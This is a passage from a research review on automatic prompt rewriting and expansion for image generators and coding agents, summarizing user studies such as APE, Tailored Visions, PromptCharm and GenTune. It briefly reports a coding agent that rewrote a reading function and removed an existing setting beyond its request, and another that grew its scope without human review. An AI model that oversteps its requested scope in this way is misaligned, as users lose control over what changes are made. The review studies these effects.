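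The decline on creative writing tasks fits the researchers' explanation that added constraints rule out good but unusual answers. The DALL-E 3 experiments showed a different pattern, in which rewriting hurt copying but not open-ended logo design. A rewriter can often work out how to solve a coding problem from the request, but it cannot infer the details of a target picture it has never seen. Whether the rewriter has the missing information may therefore matter more than whether the task has one right answer.

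### Stating the intent or hinting at it

A rewriter could also add a sentence about what the user hopes for. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, measured the effect of such sentences on one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. In each test message, someone shares something they made and wants either appreciation or criticism. The appreciation and criticism versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the opening differs, and it might say that the person is proud of what they made if they want appreciation, or start with "Be blunt" if they want criticism.

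The prompt test used 60 messages from people who wanted appreciation. A reply counted as giving them this if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback or help.

| Instruction added | Replies that honoured the wish | Approximate number out of 60 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 39 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| A vague nudge to "consider what this person is looking for" | 0.45 | 27 | 0.33 to 0.58 |
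| An explicit statement of the intent | 0.93 | 56 | 0.87 to 0.98 |

Kwon suggests that the model treated the vague nudge as permission to help. The gain from the explicit statement is clear, but the loss from the nudge is less certain because its interval overlaps the interval for no added instruction. The 60 messages also share a few templates, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat greater. Everyone in this test wanted appreciation, so the test can't show whether the nudge would have improved replies to people who wanted criticism.

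Other models may have less to gain, because three of the six in the main comparison already honoured the wish in 82% to 93% of replies without any added instruction.

Kwon trained a basic classifier on the small model's internal activity, and the classifier told the two kinds of message apart perfectly, even on phrasings it had not seen before. The model's internal activity therefore contained the difference, but this often didn't affect the reply. A rewriter that spelled out the difference would be restating something already in the message, so it could help without guessing about the user.

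However, Kwon knew the correct intent when he wrote the explicit statement, while an automatic rewriter would have to infer it. A related experiment suggests what could happen if the rewriter inferred wrongly. Kwon altered the model's internal activity to push its replies towards appreciation, which raised the share of replies that honoured the user's intent to 0.98. When he applied the same push to replies to people who had asked for criticism, the share with any feedback fell from about 0.8 to about 0.1 in two Qwen models.

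### Expanding a coding request

Short coding requests leave many details unspecified, and several recent systems expand them before or during the work. As with images, it matters whether someone checks the result against the original request or the expanded version.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to add one option to a table writer in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When the agent worked directly from the request, it changed 24 lines and passed hidden tests written for the task. The researchers then added a planning stage with a reviewer model and a critic model. The reviewer generated a question about what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic did not reject it. The agent then wrote a new reading function and removed an existing setting, neither of which the request called for. Its 32-line change failed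 the tests.

Here a reasonable-sounding question led to added scope that was clearly unwanted. The researchers chose the case to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In other cases, the same review process improved the agent's analysis of the underlying fault.

Adding detail to a prompt can cause errors even when the detail is accurate. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 47 programming problems on which less precise prompts consistently produced more correct code. In some of them, a stated limit on the input had led the model to use a buggy optimized method, and the model did better without the limit. These problems are exceptions selected for study. The paper also cites earlier work that found ambiguity worth repairing in 43.58% of benchmark descriptions, so missing detail is often harmful too.

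Checking output against the expanded version of a request measures how well it matches the expansion, not the original request. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), a case study of one large software project, an agent turned a request and one exchange about its scope into a formal specification covering 110 files. Over 14 rounds of comparing the specification with the existing code, the agent made about 85 corrections and expanded the scope to 160 files. All later stages then used the specification as their reference.

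Much of that growth may have been necessary, because the agent was finding parts of the program that depended on the ones it planned to change. But the project had no existing tests to define correct behaviour, and no person reviewed the code. If the agent had misread the request at the start, the later stages could have confirmed that the code matched the specification without exposing the mistake.

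Expanding a prompt is safer when the expansion draws on facts the system can look up. *WiseSpec* (2026) describes an agent that searches the existing code for material relevant to a request and follows the links between files. The agent then organizes the results under nine main headings, from overall architecture to implementation details. This search can show which functions a new feature must work with, but not which of two sensible behaviours the user would prefer.

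*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tested what happens when the material lacks a necessary fact. GPT-5.6 Sol turned incomplete research ideas into specifications detailed enough to implement. In one condition it received only the idea, and in the other it was also told what was missing and given the correct answer. Two human raters scored the specifications without knowing which condition had produced them. With the idea alone, the specifications scored only 30% for completeness, even though the model could write them fluently. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty was identifying and obtaining the missing information, not writing the specification.

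## User studies of asking, showing and personalizing

A system that lacks information about what a user wants can ask for it, infer it from the user's earlier prompts, or show the user the rewritten prompt and let them correct it. Researchers have tested all three approaches with users, mostly for image generation. The results are encouraging, but most studies compare a new system with people writing their own prompts, and few compare it with a rewriter that silently fills in the missing details.

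### Asking with pictures

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* presents a system, APE, that asks multiple-choice questions illustrated with sample images. In the paper's example, a hiker who has never studied prompt writing types "an app icon for hiking". APE then works as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into a list of visual features and their values. It suggests important features that the list leaves open, such as the main visual element, with a few options for each.
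2. The model generates many complete descriptions that all fit the list so far, as a sample of what the user might want.
3. APE chooses the feature to ask about, using a formula explained below.
4. It makes one image for each option, keeping the random noise the same so that the images differ mainly in that feature. The hiker sees mountains, backpacks, boots and trails, along with an "Other" button.
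5. She picks the mountains. APE adds her choice to the list, which she can read and edit, and returns to step 1.
6. When she clicks "Submit", the language model writes a prompt from the list, in a style suited to the image generator.

The score for a question in step 3 is

α × *H*, where *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the sampled descriptions that have option *i*, α is an estimate of how much the feature matters, and *H* is the entropy, which is largest when the options are equally likely. In an invented example, the descriptions are split evenly among mountains, backpacks, boots and trails as the main element, and nine in ten have a flat style while the rest have a three-dimensional one. The entropy is 2 bits for the main element and 0.47 bits for the style, so APE would ask about the main element first, unless style mattered far more.

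This method's weakness is that the shares come from the language model's assumptions about people. The questions can resolve details the model is uncertain about, but they are less likely to reveal a wrong assumption that it makes with high confidence. If almost every sunflower scene it generates has a blue sky, the entropy of the background is close to zero and APE will not ask about it. A user who wanted bare canvas would have to think of that and add it to the list.

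### What the 128 participants reported

In the main study, 128 people from Prolific each had up to 15 minutes to make an image from an idea of their own, such as a logo or a dream interior. Half used APE, and half wrote and revised their own prompts. Everyone then rated how well the system had helped them on four aspects of alignment, each on a seven-point scale. The totals averaged 21.84 with APE and 18.23 without it, a gain of 19.8%, or about 0.9 of a point per aspect.

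Only the participants knew what they had in mind, so their own ratings are a sensible measure of unstated intent. But their ideas could change. One participant said that the question about lighting "made me realize I cared about that." A high rating can therefore mean that the image came closer to what the participant originally wanted, or that the participant's idea shifted toward the options offered. Participants rated both how well the system helped them express their wishes and how well the final image matched those wishes.

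APE users and the other group reported similar workloads on all six scales of a standard questionnaire, though with 64 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference. APE users generated images 4.88 times on average before they were satisfied, compared with 8.06 times for the others. But they also answered about 11 questions each and rated only 53% of them useful. Some wanted to skip questions or go back. In theory, a question is worth asking only if answering it is less trouble for the user than a wrong guess would be, and about half of these questions may not have met that standard.

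One participant's request for a bedroom grew from 21 words to 160, with pastel murals, pop art and glossy white furniture. The new prompt was longer than Google's rewritten raccoon prompts, but its added features came from the participant's choices. The participant could also see and edit the list of features, which other participants praised. Because APE combines questions with a visible list, the study can't show how much each contributed.

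The study also had no group with an automatic rewriter. The paper makes that comparison only with simulated users, played by GPT-4o mini, which answered questions from a target image or a detailed brief that APE could not see. These are the results for 29 professional design tasks:

| Method | Similarity to the intended image |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.471 |
| Automatic rewriting | 0.513 |
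| Questions chosen by a language model without the formula | 0.596 |
| Questions chosen with the formula | 0.613 |

Simply asking questions accounted for nearly nine tenths of APE's gain over the original prompt, and the formula added little. The margins of error for all four rows overlap, so even the ranking is uncertain. A simulated user has a definite goal and unlimited patience, which favours asking. On a second set of tasks, the differences were much smaller.

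*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes an earlier system that asks clarifying questions and displays its uncertainty as an editable diagram. At least 90% of the people in its studies found this helpful. In automated tests, asking questions at least doubled a score for whether the image matched a description. APE raised the same kind of score only from about 0.89 to 0.90 on a set of prompts that both papers used. Gains on this score evidently depend a lot on how researchers set up the test.

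### Learning from earlier prompts

A rewriter with access to a user's history can fill gaps in a prompt without asking the user. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tailored Visions*, built such a rewriter for a public website that ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, now a very old image generator. When a user types a prompt, the system finds the three most similar prompts in that person's history. ChatGPT then rewrites the new prompt to suit the user's preferences while keeping its main objects.

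For the prompt "Hobbit homes", the system found the user's earlier pictures of villages and houses in the style of the Japanese animators Makoto Shinkai and Hayao Miyazaki. It then rewrote the prompt to place the homes in a tranquil hillside village and named the same two artists. They are a better guess than Greg Rutkowski, whose name Promptist routinely adds to prompts, because this user had at least asked for Shinkai and Miyazaki before.

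To test the method, Chen and colleagues took two prompts from each of 3,115 users and had ChatGPT shorten them. They checked whether each method could recover what the user had originally made. One score compared the new image with the user's own, and another compared it with a short summary of the user's usual taste, such as "snowy landscape".

| Prompt | Match to usual taste | Similarity to the user's own image |
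|---|---|---|
| Shortened prompt | 0.557 | 0.627 |
| ChatGPT rewrite without history | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| ChatGPT rewrite with three earlier prompts | 0.618 | 0.680 |
| ChatGPT rewrite with seven earlier prompts | 0.627 | 0.665 |

(For the last two rows, ChatGPT also saw a worked example.)

Rewriting without history produced images less like the user's own than the shortened prompt did, as one would expect if the rewriter filled the gaps with details it usually adds. Giving the rewriter three of the user's earlier prompts more than made up for this. With seven, the images matched the user's general taste better but the particular picture slightly worse. That slight decline could be chance, but it would also be expected if past taste were starting to override the present request.

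In one example of this risk, a user's earlier prompts included rabbits in winter snow, so the rewrite added winter snow to a request for a "super cute little rabbit". In another, a user's "Sky Waterfall" gained a towering snow mountain. Neither prompt mentioned snow, and someone who wanted a rabbit for a summer card would have had to specify the season.

The test also favors the method. Because the researchers chose the two test prompts at random, the "history" could include prompts the user wrote later, possibly including revisions of the test prompt itself. Matching a user's usual taste is also a poor measure of success when they want something different.

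An online test avoided some of these problems. The website randomly used either the original or the personalized prompt for each request, without telling users which. Across 905 images from 247 users, people saved images 17.1% more often with personalized prompts. Saving an image is a choice by the person who asked for it, so this is better evidence than an automatic score. However, the website did not test rewriting without the user's history, so some of the increase may have come from longer prompts and not from the history.

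Newer systems, including *WeFair*'s rewriter for video searches, handle users' history more cautiously. *POET*, the system that varies whatever its first images have in common, learns from feedback in the current session, which is less likely to be out of date than last month's prompts. Users choose their favourite and least favourite images so far, and a language model uses those choices and their earlier ratings to guide the next expansion.

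In a study with 28 people, this version of POET needed 1.35 fewer rounds to satisfy users than a system without varied expansion. Users also rated its images 0.65 points higher on a seven-point scale. But both systems learned from feedback, so the comparison is better evidence for varied expansion than for personalization.

### Showing the rewritten prompt

In *PromptCharm*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested a rewriter whose output users could see and change. The study compared a plain prompt editor, the same editor with Promptist as an automatic rewriter, and PromptCharm. Besides rewriting prompts, PromptCharm let users preview artistic styles, see which part of the image each word affected, change a word's weight, and repaint part of the image.

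Twelve people tried to copy a target image, and another twelve made their own picture on a given subject. Each person used all three tools.

| Measure | Plain editor | With Promptist | PromptCharm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target image (copying) | 0.479 | 0.574 | 0.648 |
| "Matches my expectations", out of 7 (own idea) | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| "Aesthetically pleasing", out of 7 (own idea) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

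In the copying task, people did better with Promptist than with the plain editor, whereas hidden rewriting made copies worse in the DALL-E 3 experiment. The task favored Promptist, so the difference may not be due to people seeing the rewritten prompt. The researchers made the targets from complex prompts that Stable Diffusion users had written, then created the starting prompts by removing the style words, which are the kind of words Promptist was trained to add.

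When people worked on their own ideas, Promptist made little difference to either rating, while PromptCharm's controls raised both by about a point. The groups were small, and the extra controls did much more than reveal a rewritten prompt. Still, one participant said that with Promptist alone they could not choose among the suggested art styles because they lacked the expert knowledge. This suggests that seeing the text may not be enough, because a user has to know what a term like "thomas kinkade" does to the picture to decide whether to delete it.

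Professionals have trouble reading rewritten prompts too. For *GenTune*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed ten professional and student designers of settings for games and films, who often used language models to expand their prompts. Most struggled to find the part of a long prompt that controlled a particular object. After an edit, some couldn't tell whether they had changed the right words. The images also contained things the prompt didn't mention, and editing the text didn't help with those.

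The researchers then built GenTune, which lets a designer click on an object in the image to find the matching words in the prompt. They compared it with a similar tool in a study of 20 designers. Both tools displayed the full rewritten prompt, so seeing the prompt doesn't explain any difference in the results. Designers found it easier to connect words with objects in GenTune, and they rated it 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale for effective refinement. They needed an average of 5.3 attempts to make a set of four changes with GenTune, compared with 6.8 with the other tool.

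GenTune also redrew the image from an edited prompt in a new way, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Its links were less reliable in crowded scenes, such as a laboratory full of similar bottles. Edits could still have side effects. For example, a building one designer liked disappeared after a change elsewhere.

These studies suggest that a visible prompt is most useful when people can tell what each part does. They provide less evidence on whether people notice drift, because participants were mainly trying to improve an image rather than check a rewritten prompt against their request.

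### Expansion as a proposal

Questions work best for people who have a preference and can recognize it. The sunflower developer may have had no view about clouds until they appeared in a picture. An elaborate expansion can be a good way for such a user to find out what they want, if the system presents it as a suggestion and makes it easy to refuse.

Designers in the GenTune study gave examples of welcome surprises. One asked for a tram and also got overhead power lines, which the designer had not thought of. But another said that clients often want the rest of the image to stay exactly the same. The power lines would help in an early sketch, but adding them to an approved design would be a mistake.

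Many users of *POET* began a session without clear criteria, and one said she was curious to see what the system would generate. Later in the session, they wanted particular things, such as a rainy, cosy style or a specific breed of dog. In the part of the study without personalization, POET's varied images scored 0.6 points higher for satisfaction than ordinary ones. The scenarios favoured variety, though, since one starting prompt asked for "a range of users" and another for a poster to attract "a variety of visitors".

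Telling an image generator to leave something out can fail. When one participant told the generator not to use Superman as the only example of a character, the images still looked like Superman. So if a rewriter adds a sunset, deleting it from the rewritten prompt is safer than asking for a picture without one. To avoid the sunset, the user needs either a prompt they can see and edit or several different images to choose from.

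Suggestions may also do less for users' sense that the work is their own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) tested this with people writing stories with an AI assistant. When users had to hold down a button or move a slider to submit a prompt, they wrote longer prompts and felt more strongly that the story was theirs. Adding AI suggestions for expanding the prompt made prompts even longer but did not increase the feeling of ownership. This may matter more to writers than to people who want a quick picture.

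### Comparisons still missing

The studies leave large gaps between the methods that a developer would have to choose from:

| Comparison | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Hidden rewriting or a nearly unchanged prompt | Two large experiments by Jahani and colleagues |
| Visible rewriting or a plain editor | 24 people, in the PromptCharm studies |
| Questions or writing one's own prompts | 128 people, in the APE study |
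| History-based rewriting or the original prompt | 247 users, in *Tailored Visions* |
| Questions or automatic rewriting | None found; simulated users only |
| History-based or ordinary rewriting | None found; automatic scores only |
| The same rewrite, hidden or visible | None found |
| Questions or an expansion that the user can edit | None found |

Comparing hidden with visible rewriting would be simple. The DALL-E 3 experiments could have included another group that saw GPT-4's version of the prompt and could edit it before the generator ran. If people in that group had copied the target as well as the verbatim group did, then showing the rewrite would have been enough to prevent the loss in performance. If they had clicked through without reading it, they would have done about as badly as people whose prompts were rewritten without their seeing it.
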